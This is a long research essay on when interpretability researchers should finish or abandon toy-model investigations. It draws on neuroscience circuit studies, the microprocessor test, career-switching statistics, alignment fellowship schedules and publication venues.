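Matching behaviour is also a weak test. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a second network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. We learn nothing about either animal from this, since worms have no legs and the trained network did all the learning. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

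In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe this difference as one between a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. By that definition, a walking fly with a worm's brain is at best a simulation. An explanation of a toy model needs to meet the standard for emulation, because people want to use it to predict what the network will do in untested situations.

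Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible on worms, young zebrafish and flies, to find out which details matter before anyone attempts a larger brain. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that surprisingly few details matter. They start with an artificial network that has to solve a task and add simple biological limits, such as a limited energy budget and no negative firing rates. They say such models can predict what individual neurons in a brain respond to. If this holds widely, researchers could learn a great deal from many simple models without a complete account of any brain.

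Complete maps have also been useful without a full simulation. The 2026 review *Connectomes* describes how researchers listed every input of a certain type to the neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The list suggested that a group of eight neurons influences the fly's escape circuit. Nobody had proposed this before, and experiments confirmed it. A sample of the connections could easily have missed such a small group.

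### Many circuits with one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is even smaller, with about 30 neurons that control stomach movements. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups repeatedly fire in turn. Biologists have known the wiring for decades and, unlike worm researchers, could record from the neurons with electrodes from the start.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of its connections to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. For each synapse they tried five or six strengths, from zero to the strongest that would make a difference, which gives 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, or 150 combinations. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits and compared them with recordings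 from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures are also within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The variety among the 452,516 circuits matters more than the 2.2%, which means little because it depends on which strengths and neurons the researchers chose to try. The circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tried. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every measure, most synapses varied over the whole range. A much simpler model gave a similar result in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), where 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more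 than 94% of their allowed range.

The exception was the synapse from the second group of neurons to the third. Its strength was above 3 units in only 0.1% of the working circuits, although Prinz and colleagues had tried values up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. A biologist who measured one lobster perfectly would have seen a weak synapse there, but could not have known that this value was essential and most of the others weren't. The comparison also depended on decades of close work on the ganglion, which gave Prinz and colleagues the wiring to simulate, realistic neurons and the recordings that defined the right rhythm.

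This makes "finished" ambiguous. A researcher who wants to explain how one particular circuit produces its rhythm needs all of that circuit's values. Each synapse can vary widely across circuits, but within one circuit, a change in one value often requires compensating changes in others. If the goal is instead to learn what every working circuit has in common, most of the exact values in any one circuit are irrelevant. Researchers who study toy models face the same choice of goals, and the networks that learned modular addition differed even more than these circuits, since some used different algorithms.

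Whether to explain one network completely or many partially depends on what the explanation is for. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that circuits that look identical in normal conditions may respond differently when disturbed. Someone deciding whether a particular AI system is safe therefore needs to know how that system would respond, not just what similar systems usually have in common. But researchers rarely study a toy model because they need to rely on that exact network. They usually want to learn something general, and for that purpose a partial account of fifty copies may be more useful than a complete account of one.

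General findings can also concern how circuits respond to disturbances. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (2025) changed either the synaptic strengths or the neurons' electrical properties in 100 model circuits that had similar rhythms but different parameter values. The rhythms withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons, which could have been a quirk of one circuit if only one had been tested.

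### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody has the right explanation of the worm's or the lobster's nervous system, so neither animal can be used to test whether neuroscientists' methods lead to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and early Atari games. Other researchers had already mapped every connection among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that reproduces the state of each wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

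They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves 385 that affected only one or two games. A neuroscientist with the same result might announce the discovery of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need when it started and another didn't. The other methods had similar problems:

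| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few match it closely | Those examined have no direct role in brightness |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the method missed an important one |
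| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording knew the wiring perfectly and could record everything, so more data wouldn't have helped. They could predict the chip's every step by running the simulator, but that didn't explain the chip. An engineer explains it by describing parts such as adders and registers, which store numbers, and showing how these parts carry out instructions, but none of the methods recovered that description.

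Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because starting a game involves many operations at once. They also doubt that their results for three games would generalise to others, so testing more games would probably have exposed some of the false labels with little extra work.

The test is a warning about the methods, but it doesn't prove that they fail on brains. Jonas and Kording used standard methods in a deliberately simple way, and they accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. People designed the chip in separate parts with clear purposes, so it certainly has a description that people can understand, whereas a brain produced by evolution or a network produced by training might not.

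The test was possible because people already understood the chip completely. With a thousand half-understood chips, nobody could have said which results were misleading. This is a strong reason for alignment researchers to finish at least a few toy models, though not necessarily most of them, since each finished one can be used to check many methods. An essay in The Transmitter describes how researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one part at a time gives an inaccurate picture. They proposed silencing combinations of parts instead, and later applied that method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

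### Where the comparison with neural networks fails

A researcher can read the strength and sign of every connection in a neural network, and the network has no counterpart to neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the worm's wiring. The worm's wiring diagram lacked the information that a network's file contains, so its failure to predict the worm's activity isn't evidence that a complete analysis of a toy model would also fail. The microprocessor is a closer comparison, because Jonas and Kording also had full access to the system they studied. Their work suggests that understanding a system takes more than having all its numbers.

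Experiments on artificial networks also take far less money and time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost $16,500 per neuron. Randi and colleagues recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, or up to about 75 hours in total, and still couldn't classify many of the pairs. ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and an ordinary computer could test all 240 ordered pairs on thousands of inputs in seconds.

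Small networks take little time or money to train and study, which makes an investigation easier to finish but also easier to leave. Brenner's group spent about two decades turning *C. elegans* into an animal that other laboratories could use. The foraging model favors a longer stay when switching takes longer, so the worm researchers' commitment was sensible. Their example isn't a good argument for spending years on one small network when a new one takes an afternoon to train.

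The third difference is that researchers can retrain a network from new random starting weights. Biologists can't rerun the lobster's evolution to see which features recur, so Prinz and colleagues had to use simulated circuits. A toy-model researcher can train a hundred actual networks before explaining any in detail, see which features recur, and then decide whether the other features are worth explaining.

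The worm is easier to study than a toy model in one respect, because every worm has the same 302 neurons in nearly the same places. Randi and colleagues could therefore combine results from 113 animals, and a laboratory today can build on what another learned about the same neuron in 1985. A neuron in one trained network usually has no counterpart in the next, so detailed findings about a toy model accumulate only if other researchers study the same saved copy, as they did with the original modular addition network. Most toy models are only ever studied by one team, and then the details of one copy are of little use to anyone else.

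## What career statistics show about switching and persisting

There don't seem to be any statistics on researchers who leave a half-understood toy model for another one, but several groups have used large databases of papers to compare scientists who change topic with scientists who stay. Their results seem to conflict, since papers on a new topic tend to attract fewer citations, yet scientists' best periods tend to follow a spell of trying different topics.

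### Moving far and moving often

The best-known result is the pivot penalty, which Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025. For millions of papers, they measured how far each one departed from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. About 7% of the papers that stayed closest were hits, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those that moved furthest. The penalty also appeared when an outside event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into a new area. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because these researchers had a reason to move other than a failing project.

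*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but raises concerns about the use of journals instead of fields and the timing of rewards. If citations to unfamiliar work arrive late, for example, counting them early will make the penalty look too large.

Hill and colleagues' evidence suggests that people who move lose some of the benefit of their expertise, reputation and contacts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) looked for a penalty among people who had little of these to lose. It analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public university, which, unlike most data on careers, include people who were turned away. Applicants who moved an average distance from the subject of their last degree were 5.3% less likely to be admitted, a difference of 0.8 percentage points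 on a base rate of 15%. Those who moved and enrolled took longer to graduate than other students, but published about as much and received about as many citations.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, measured how often scientists switch topics rather than how far they move. They studied 3,420 physicists and grouped each one's papers into topics by their shared references. The switching probability is the chance that a physicist's next paper is on a different topic from the last. The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than the others at every career stage. The most productive 10% switched less than the others for about the first 12 years and more after that.

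A physicist can switch topics in this sense without abandoning either one. Someone who writes six papers, alternating between two topics, switches at all five opportunities, compared with only once for someone who writes three papers on one topic and then three on the other. Physicists who started their careers more recently switched more often without covering more topics in total, apparently because they worked on several at once.

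Zeng and colleagues recommend that funders encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics, but their data only weakly support that advice. Everyone in the main sample had published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals, a threshold met by only about 1.4% of authors in the database. The results were similar for authors with at least 20 papers, but that sample still leaves out people who switched early and then left physics.

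### Exploring before concentrating

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked at the order in which people explore and concentrate. A hot streak is a period in which someone's work has much more impact than is usual for that person. For each of 20,040 scientists, they measured the variety of topics before and during the streak with

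H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where n is the number of papers and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. Six papers on one topic give 0, and six papers on six topics give 1. Two papers on each of three topics give 0.61.

The chemist John Fenn is one example. His papers scored 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a technique that later won him a Nobel Prize. Across all the scientists, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when exploration gave way to concentration, and less likely than the baseline to begin after exploration alone or with concentration alone. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

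The increase is modest. A baseline chance of 10% would rise to about 12%. The number of hot streaks researchers find also depends on how they look for them. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) re-ran part of the method on citation data without smoothing and found at least one streak for only about 30% of researchers.

The topic the scientists concentrated on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. Some must have returned to a topic they had set aside, which is easier with good notes.

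Many people expect the job security of tenure to encourage riskier research. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracked 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. After tenure, about two-thirds started a new topic and about one-third dropped an old one, but almost all kept at least one old topic. Their papers also combined earlier research in more unusual ways than before, and fewer became highly cited.

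Among the roughly 5,000 researchers who started a new topic, the old topics had produced the highest share of hits before tenure. After tenure, papers on the new topics did better than further papers on the old ones. Tripodi and colleagues think the old topics may have had diminishing returns, as the foraging model would predict. But the comparison includes only people who published on their new topic, so someone who tried one for two years and published nothing on it would not count as having started one.

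### How selection could produce these patterns

Scientists decide when to switch topics based partly on how their work is going. Suppose, for example, that 100 able researchers have a 40% chance of a hit with each paper and 100 less able ones have a 10% chance, whatever the topic. Everyone stays with a topic after a hit and switches after a miss. With their first papers, 40 of the able researchers and 10 of the others have a hit.

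| Group | Hits with the first paper | Hits with the next paper |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 who stay | 100% | 34% |
| The 150 who switch | 0% | 22% |

Changing topic has no effect in this example, and able researchers have a 40% chance of success with their next paper whether they switch or not. But researchers who switch still do worse on average than those who stay, because a larger share of those who stay are able.

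Comparing each group with its own past gives the opposite result, since the switchers improve and the others get worse. Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields* describes a study by Tao Jia and colleagues, which found that scientists who changed topics more also had larger gains in their own impact. This looks like the reverse of the pivot penalty, but selection could produce both results.

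It could also produce the patterns around tenure. If a university gives tenure to the 50 researchers who had a hit, their hit rate will fall from 100% to 34%, even if tenure changes nothing. Suppose each of them then tries one paper on the old topic and one on a new topic, each with a 34% chance of being a hit. If they publish all the papers on old topics but drop 16 of the 33 unsuccessful ones on new topics, half of the published papers on new topics will be hits.

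For the hot streaks, a researcher who follows the same rule and whose results are miss, miss, hit, hit, miss would work on topics A, B, C, C and C. The run of hits starts just as the researcher goes from exploring topics to concentrating on one, although the choice of topic didn't affect any of the results.

Some evidence suggests that scientists are somewhat more likely to change fields when they have been less successful in their current one. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), authors are more likely to move into AI after years without a publication and less likely in years when they publish a lot. In Xiang and colleagues' data, the applicants who moved furthest had slightly lower undergraduate grades than those who stayed in their subject, 3.53 against 3.61. Scientists also move for reasons that these databases rarely record,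 such as a grant ending or a rival publishing first.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Xiang and colleagues still found a penalty after controlling for grades, as Liu and colleagues did their pattern after controlling for stable differences between individuals. But neither adjustment can remove the effect of a bad year, which might lead someone both to switch and to publish weaker papers.

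### Do order and distance reconcile the results?

*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tried to resolve the contradictions by measuring how often physicists switched areas separately from how far they moved. The main sample contains 25,245 physicists with at least 10 papers each. At first, Yang and colleagues also found that physicists who switched more had fewer citations per paper. But physicists with more citations were less likely to change area with their next paper, and the link between switching and citations almost disappeared when the study compared physicists with similar past success.

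They then measured how often each physicist's papers entered an area missing from the previous five papers, and how far the topics were from those of the same five. Physicists who moved more often tended to receive more citations later, while those who moved farther tended to receive fewer. The 14% who moved often over short distances did best. In one comparison, they received 19% more citations per later paper than those who moved rarely but far, and in another about 10% more than everyone else. The pattern also appeared in chemistry and biomedicine. These results don't show that anyone would benefit from copying these researchers, who may be better at noticing promising questions nearby.

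The pivot penalty and the hot-streak findings are largely compatible once we account for how far a scientist moves. Liu and colleagues identified topics by comparing a scientist's papers with each other, so a scientist can explore several topics within a narrow field. Someone who tries a few neighbouring topics and then concentrates on one would fit the hot-streak pattern and mostly avoid the penalty for moving far.

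*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) reviews a study that divided biomedical researchers' careers into three-year periods. Citations were higher for researchers who specialised within a period, and also for those who changed their subject between periods. A count of topics over a whole career would not show this, because it ignores the order in which researchers worked on them.

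Distance may also explain why studies disagree about whether switching has become more common. Zeng and colleagues found that it had. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1.4 million scientists, by a different Yang, which found that switching had declined. That analysis measured how much the references in new papers overlap with those in old ones, so both findings could be right if scientists now alternate more often between closer topics.

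Other differences come from what the studies count as success. In the analysis of 1.4 million scientists, a standard increase in switching made a paper 39% more likely to be disruptive, roughly meaning that later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists who range across many fields remain more disruptive throughout their careers but publish fewer papers. A researcher who wants steady output could reasonably read this evidence differently from one who wants to change a field.

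The pace of change in the field could also matter, but the evidence still conflicts. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers from 2003 to 2022, a period that includes the rise of deep learning. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of new papers with that of older ones. After 2013, ten more points of persistence were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, but with a citation rank about 2 percentile points lower. Before 2013, persistence had no clear link with citations. But *Specialisation and experience of research teams* also describes a study of the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, which argues that specialists do better when new knowledge arrives quickly.

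Bao and colleagues' result is the closest to alignment research, but their measure counts a new method as a move even if the problem stays the same. Someone who returned to modular addition with a new method, such as compact proofs, could therefore score as less persistent than someone who applied an old method to a new network.

### What publication records leave out

These databases are built from published papers, so they hardly record abandoned projects. The exploration they show before a hot streak is published work too. Fenn, for example, wrote papers on his earlier topics. Someone who tried twenty topics and dropped each before publishing would not appear to have explored at all. The hot-streak result therefore supports finishing several small projects before committing to a large one at least as well as it supports dropping projects early.

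The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* describes a survey that asked 270 life scientists how much of their early training they had spent on their first topic. Those who had spent a moderate amount of time on it later produced the most novel work. This is closer to the question of when to stop, but the sample is small, and the scientists had to remember how they had divided their time years earlier.

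Citation counts also don't measure whether a result was right. Chughtai and colleagues' account of the card-shuffling networks gained citations from the papers that showed it was incomplete. The car-to-dog circuit became the standard example of superposition, although Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. Both would be successes by citation count, which also doesn't measure whether either made an AI system safer.

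Most moves between toy models are also much smaller than the moves in these studies. Yang and colleagues describe a switch from statistics to machine learning as fairly close. A researcher who goes from modular addition to card shuffling keeps the same tools and colleagues and cites many of the same papers, so Zeng and colleagues' method might well assign both projects to one topic. The researcher loses some detailed knowledge of one network, but little expertise or reputation. The pivot penalty is therefore a poor argument for finishing a toy model, though it is more relevant to a physicist considering a move into interpretability.

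For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues' advice to young scientists is compatible with Nanda's advice to change projects every week or two. A beginner could follow both by doing many short projects in one area.

Research teams could collect better evidence themselves. When a time box ends and a team can't decide whether to continue, it could toss a coin and record the result. Later, it could compare what the extended and dropped projects led to, including what people did with the time they saved by dropping a project. Tossing a coin would remove the selection problem. But if an extension raised the chance of a useful result from 20% to 40%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 160 undecided cases, so several teams would have to pool their records.

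## Fellowship schedules and the length of projects

Many newcomers to alignment research do their first project in a fellowship that ends on a fixed date, so they don't decide for themselves when to stop. The date can also influence which question they choose and how far they get with it.

### Four programmes in 2026

MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its summer round lasted 12 weeks, and according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the next one ran for 10, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a final symposium. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a strong project and a mentor's endorsement as requirements for an extension. About 80% of recent applicants got one.

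The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. It lasted six when it launched in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but treats strong performance as a sign that a fellow would fit in there. More than 40% of earlier fellows received full-time offers.

LASR Labs puts people in London into teams of three or four. They spend a week comparing possible projects and the other 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper, which serves as evidence that they can do research. SPAR is remote and part-time, at 5 to 20 hours a week. Its spring round runs from 16 February to 16 May, so participants work 65 to 260 hours in total, or at most six and a half full-time weeks. SPAR asks mentors for projects that fit this period and gives prizes for the best posters and talks.

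| Programme | Length | Expected by the end | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 or 12 weeks | A research plan and a presentation | 6 or 12 months of funding |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | A public output, such as a paper | A possible extension or job offer |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | A submitted paper | Informal work with the supervisor |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | A presentation at a Demo Day | Optional continuation |

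### What fellows produce

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. The share for all alumni could be from 31%, if nobody who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if they all had. About three-quarters of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Half were working or interning on alignment at the time of the survey, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

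The other programmes report similar or higher figures, but they do so on pages meant to attract applicants, and they give no response rates. Anthropic says over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, and SPAR says most of its projects lead to a paper. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, and that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security.

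So fellows do seem to finish papers, but it is less clear whether they have finished their investigations. In 2024, 36 fellows took part in a MATS extension, which lasted four months at the time. MATS found that they had generally just started to build momentum during the 10-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published something, counting blog posts and code. The MATS report also relies on small surveys, with 16 and 18 replies.

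A later analysis, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, allows a rough comparison between fellows who left after the main programme and those who stayed for an extension:

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% of 26 fellows | 76% of 25 |
| 6 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
| 8 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |

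Fellows with extensions published more in every cohort, but MATS had chosen them partly for their strong projects, so many would probably have published more anyway. However, in a 2025 survey that MATS considers skewed towards successful alumni, 33% of the 18 cohort 8 respondents with extensions had published, compared with 40% of the 15 without.

Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of short and long alignment programmes. Researchers could start with Anthropic's move from six months to four and MATS's switch from 12 weeks to 10, though the fellows and their projects changed too.

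### How an end date changes the choice of question

Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks and needs three of them to write up the results, which leaves nine for research. Some questions take one step to answer, while others take two or three. Each step takes five weeks on average but, like the breakthroughs in the one-prize model of search, can come at any moment. With λ = 0.2 steps per week, the chance of completing n steps in T weeks is

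1 − e^(−λT) × [1 + λT + … + (λT)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

A six-month extension would raise the research time from nine weeks to 35:

| Steps needed | Chance of an answer in 9 weeks | Chance of an answer in 35 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% |
| 3 | 27% | 97% |

A fellow who must have something to present will naturally choose a one-step question, which can be the wrong choice for the field. In nine weeks, the fellow could expect to answer 1.8 one-step questions. If a three-step answer is worth ten one-step answers, attempting a three-step question is worth 2.7 one-step answers on average, but the fellow would have nothing to show in almost three cases out of four.

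The extension only partly solves this. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into it for extra months of work. But fellows choose their question before they know whether they will get the extension, and they have to impress a mentor before the main programme ends.

A short fellowship also lowers the value of any work whose benefits come later. Someone with a permanent position might spend a month building a tool for analysing small networks and then use it for years, but a fellow with nine weeks would have only five left to use it.

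Short fellowships probably lead researchers to start more toy-model investigations but finish fewer of them. Small networks suit a short programme because experiments take minutes and a fellow can almost always describe some part of what the network does. Explaining the rest, as ARC tried to do with its 432-parameter network, can take many more steps.

The end date also makes fellows start writing earlier. The NeurIPS deadline fell in the eighth week of the 2024 extension, and MATS observed that such deadlines shaped how fellows worked. One respondent to the alumni survey complained that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken "quite a bit of time away from research".

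### Who continues the project?

Some projects take longer than the fellowship schedule allows. In the MATS round of early 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and others studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They posted preliminary results in April, after the main programme had ended, and a full paper in June. The paper showed that in each of 13 open models, a single direction in the internal activity controls refusal. Ten weeks would have been enough to develop the idea, but not to test it on that many models.

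Other projects can end without leaving much undone. In October 2026, Anthropic described a Fellows Program project, led by Kola Ayonrinde, that improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. Ayonrinde's version sorts the positions into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. The project ended with a post, code and an online demonstration, and anyone using the old lens can swap in the new one. This kind of question suits a fixed schedule because there was an existing method to beat and a way to measure success. Ayonrinde also had relevant experience, having supervised a LASR Labs team earlier that year. Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons, another Anthropic Fellows project, continued into a second part.

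In a MATS project from before 2025, new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research but didn't at first know that this person existed. MATS estimates that an introduction could have saved them several weeks of a 10-week programme. It suggested keeping better track of past projects, though it also expected mentors to point fellows to relevant earlier work.

Whether anyone continues a project after the fellowship depends a lot on where the fellow goes next. Of the 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up survey five months after the 2024 extension, six were doing independent research and four were in PhD programmes, where they could perhaps continue their projects. One respondent to the earlier alumni survey was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project at Imperial College London. But three of the 18 had no job, and someone who joins a company usually has to work on that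 company's problems.

Even a short gap in funding can cause people to leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of interrupted research grants, describes a laboratory technician who was unsure about the next grant and took another job before the money came. MATS usually starts its extension about two weeks after the main programme, so fellows who get an extension mostly avoid this problem. In the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers run, fellows frequently receive funding and supervision afterwards to complete their project.

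### What a fixed end date is good for

A deadline makes people write up work they might otherwise set aside. This matters most for abandoned projects, because a fellow who has failed to explain a network still has to present something at the symposium, and the next person can learn from it. A plan due in week six also gives fellows time to run any missing experiments, which they wouldn't have if they started the paper in week twelve.

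The end date also tells fellows when to stop, so nobody has to negotiate it. When the programme ends, a fellow can drop a disappointing network without admitting defeat or overruling a mentor. MATS weakens this advantage by asking for a strong project before it grants an extension. This gives fellows a reason to defend their current project, even though some would do better to spend the extra six months on a new one.

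Short programmes let the field try many directions at once. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. That summer, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing and travel. This is a small sum for finding out whether an idea deserves a year of work. Some programmes also include a shorter trial. Fellows in MATS's Anthropic stream get about a week to test several projects before ranking them, and LASR Labs spends its first week comparing research agendas. In a 12-week programme, a fellow who drops an idea in the first week loses far less time than one who drops it in the eighth.

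### What happens when scientists get more time

There is better evidence on long-term funding in biomedical research. In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed scientists for five years, was lenient at the first renewal and let them change direction. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

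By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Each paper was therefore about 40% more likely to reach the top 1%. HHMI investigators also produced more papers that attracted few citations, and they changed direction more often. One would expect these results if long funding encourages people to try three-step questions.

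But HHMI also gave its investigators more money and fewer constraints. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) points out that it is hard to say which of these differences mattered. HHMI chose the people it expected to do best, and even a careful comparison group may not fully correct for that.

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and duration would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. They made all professors less concerned with speed, but no more likely to work on the accuracy or reliability of their results. Changing a grant by 15–30%, a realistic amount, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

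Fellows have no tenure, so a longer programme might not make them bolder as long as they need a paper to get their next job. But even MATS's shorter extension roughly triples a fellow's time, which is a much bigger change than 15–30%. The professors were also predicting their own behaviour, and they had other grants to fall back on.

### Deadlines for projects with several stages

A programme could also keep its length and change what happens when fellows run out of time. In the example with λ = 0.2, a fellow with two weeks of research left has a 33% chance of finishing if one step remains, but only 6% if two remain. A fellow with two steps left would be sensible to give up and look for something easier to present.

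In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016), Brett Green and Curtis Taylor model a funder who pays for a two-stage project. Only the researcher knows whether the first stage is complete, and the researcher could secretly spend the money on something else. The best contract guarantees funding up to a soft deadline. A researcher who reports progress at that point gets a fairly short, hard deadline for the second stage. One who doesn't goes on probation, during which the funder ends the project with the same probability in each period until the researcher reports progress. Since no fixed end date gets closer during probation, the researcher still has a reason to keep working on the first stage.

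MATS's extension resembles the model's soft deadline, but a fellow without visible progress is likely to leave rather than go on probation. The model doesn't closely fit fellowships because it assumes that researchers would rather not do the work. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend.

Two other results from Green and Taylor are more useful here. The funder benefits from making progress reports slightly burdensome for the researcher, which partly justifies the proposal that one MATS alum resented. The funder also does worse if researchers can't observe their own progress, which is often the case with toy models. With ARC's circuit of logic gates, for example, the score hardly moved until just before the breakthrough.

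Reviewers can't easily see such progress either. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The correlations in three successive cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores were almost unrelated to whether a fellow later published. They may measure something else of value, such as a project's relevance to AI risk, but they would be a poor way to choose which investigations to extend by six months. Mentors see the work every week, so a programme that wants more finished toy models could ask them to endorse some fellows who have no result yet but can explain what their next step is and what it would settle.

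## Blog posts and the publication of unfinished work

When a fellow runs out of time with half an explanation, whether the work is complete enough to publish depends partly on where they publish it. A researcher can post one plot and a question on the forum LessWrong, but a conference paper needs a claim that will satisfy reviewers. The same toy-model investigation could be ready for LessWrong after two weeks and for a conference after ten months.

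### From lab-meeting remarks to long essays

Anthropic's Circuits Updates are closer to the forum post. The interpretability team was already publishing them in May 2023, and that month's edition was introduced with the same explanation used now. An edition can include minor points and early results from projects the team expects to publish more on.

The May 2026 edition shows how early the team is willing to publish. Two features inside a model can both respond to the word "green", even if suppressing only one of them changes the model's answer about the colour of grass. The researchers tested whether they could identify the influential feature by looking at which later features it connects to. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates in each group, with a score of 0 for always putting the right feature first and 0.5 for guessing. The usual descriptions gave 0.446, and adding the connections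 improved this to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups of features, and Anthropic describes the problem as "far from solved". Ten groups would be enough to start a useful conversation in a lab meeting, though a conference reviewer would probably have asked for many more.

A reader who hopes to continue work published in this format can't tell from the general introduction alone whether a particular item is free to pick up or whether the team is about to publish a paper on it.

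Long essays can also come out before the technical evidence. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons appeared 26 days before its companion paper, so critics spent that time arguing about a broad claim before they could examine most of the experiments.

### A journal that demanded polish

The journal *Distill* tried the opposite approach. When it launched in March 2017, Nielsen (2017) described its ideal article as a single environment combining explanation, code, data and interactive graphics. The Circuits project published *Zoom In* there in 2020.

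Distill considered only complete articles and refused anything substantially similar to work that had appeared elsewhere. A researcher who only partly understood a network therefore had nothing to submit, and posting early findings on a blog could have led Distill to reject a later article.

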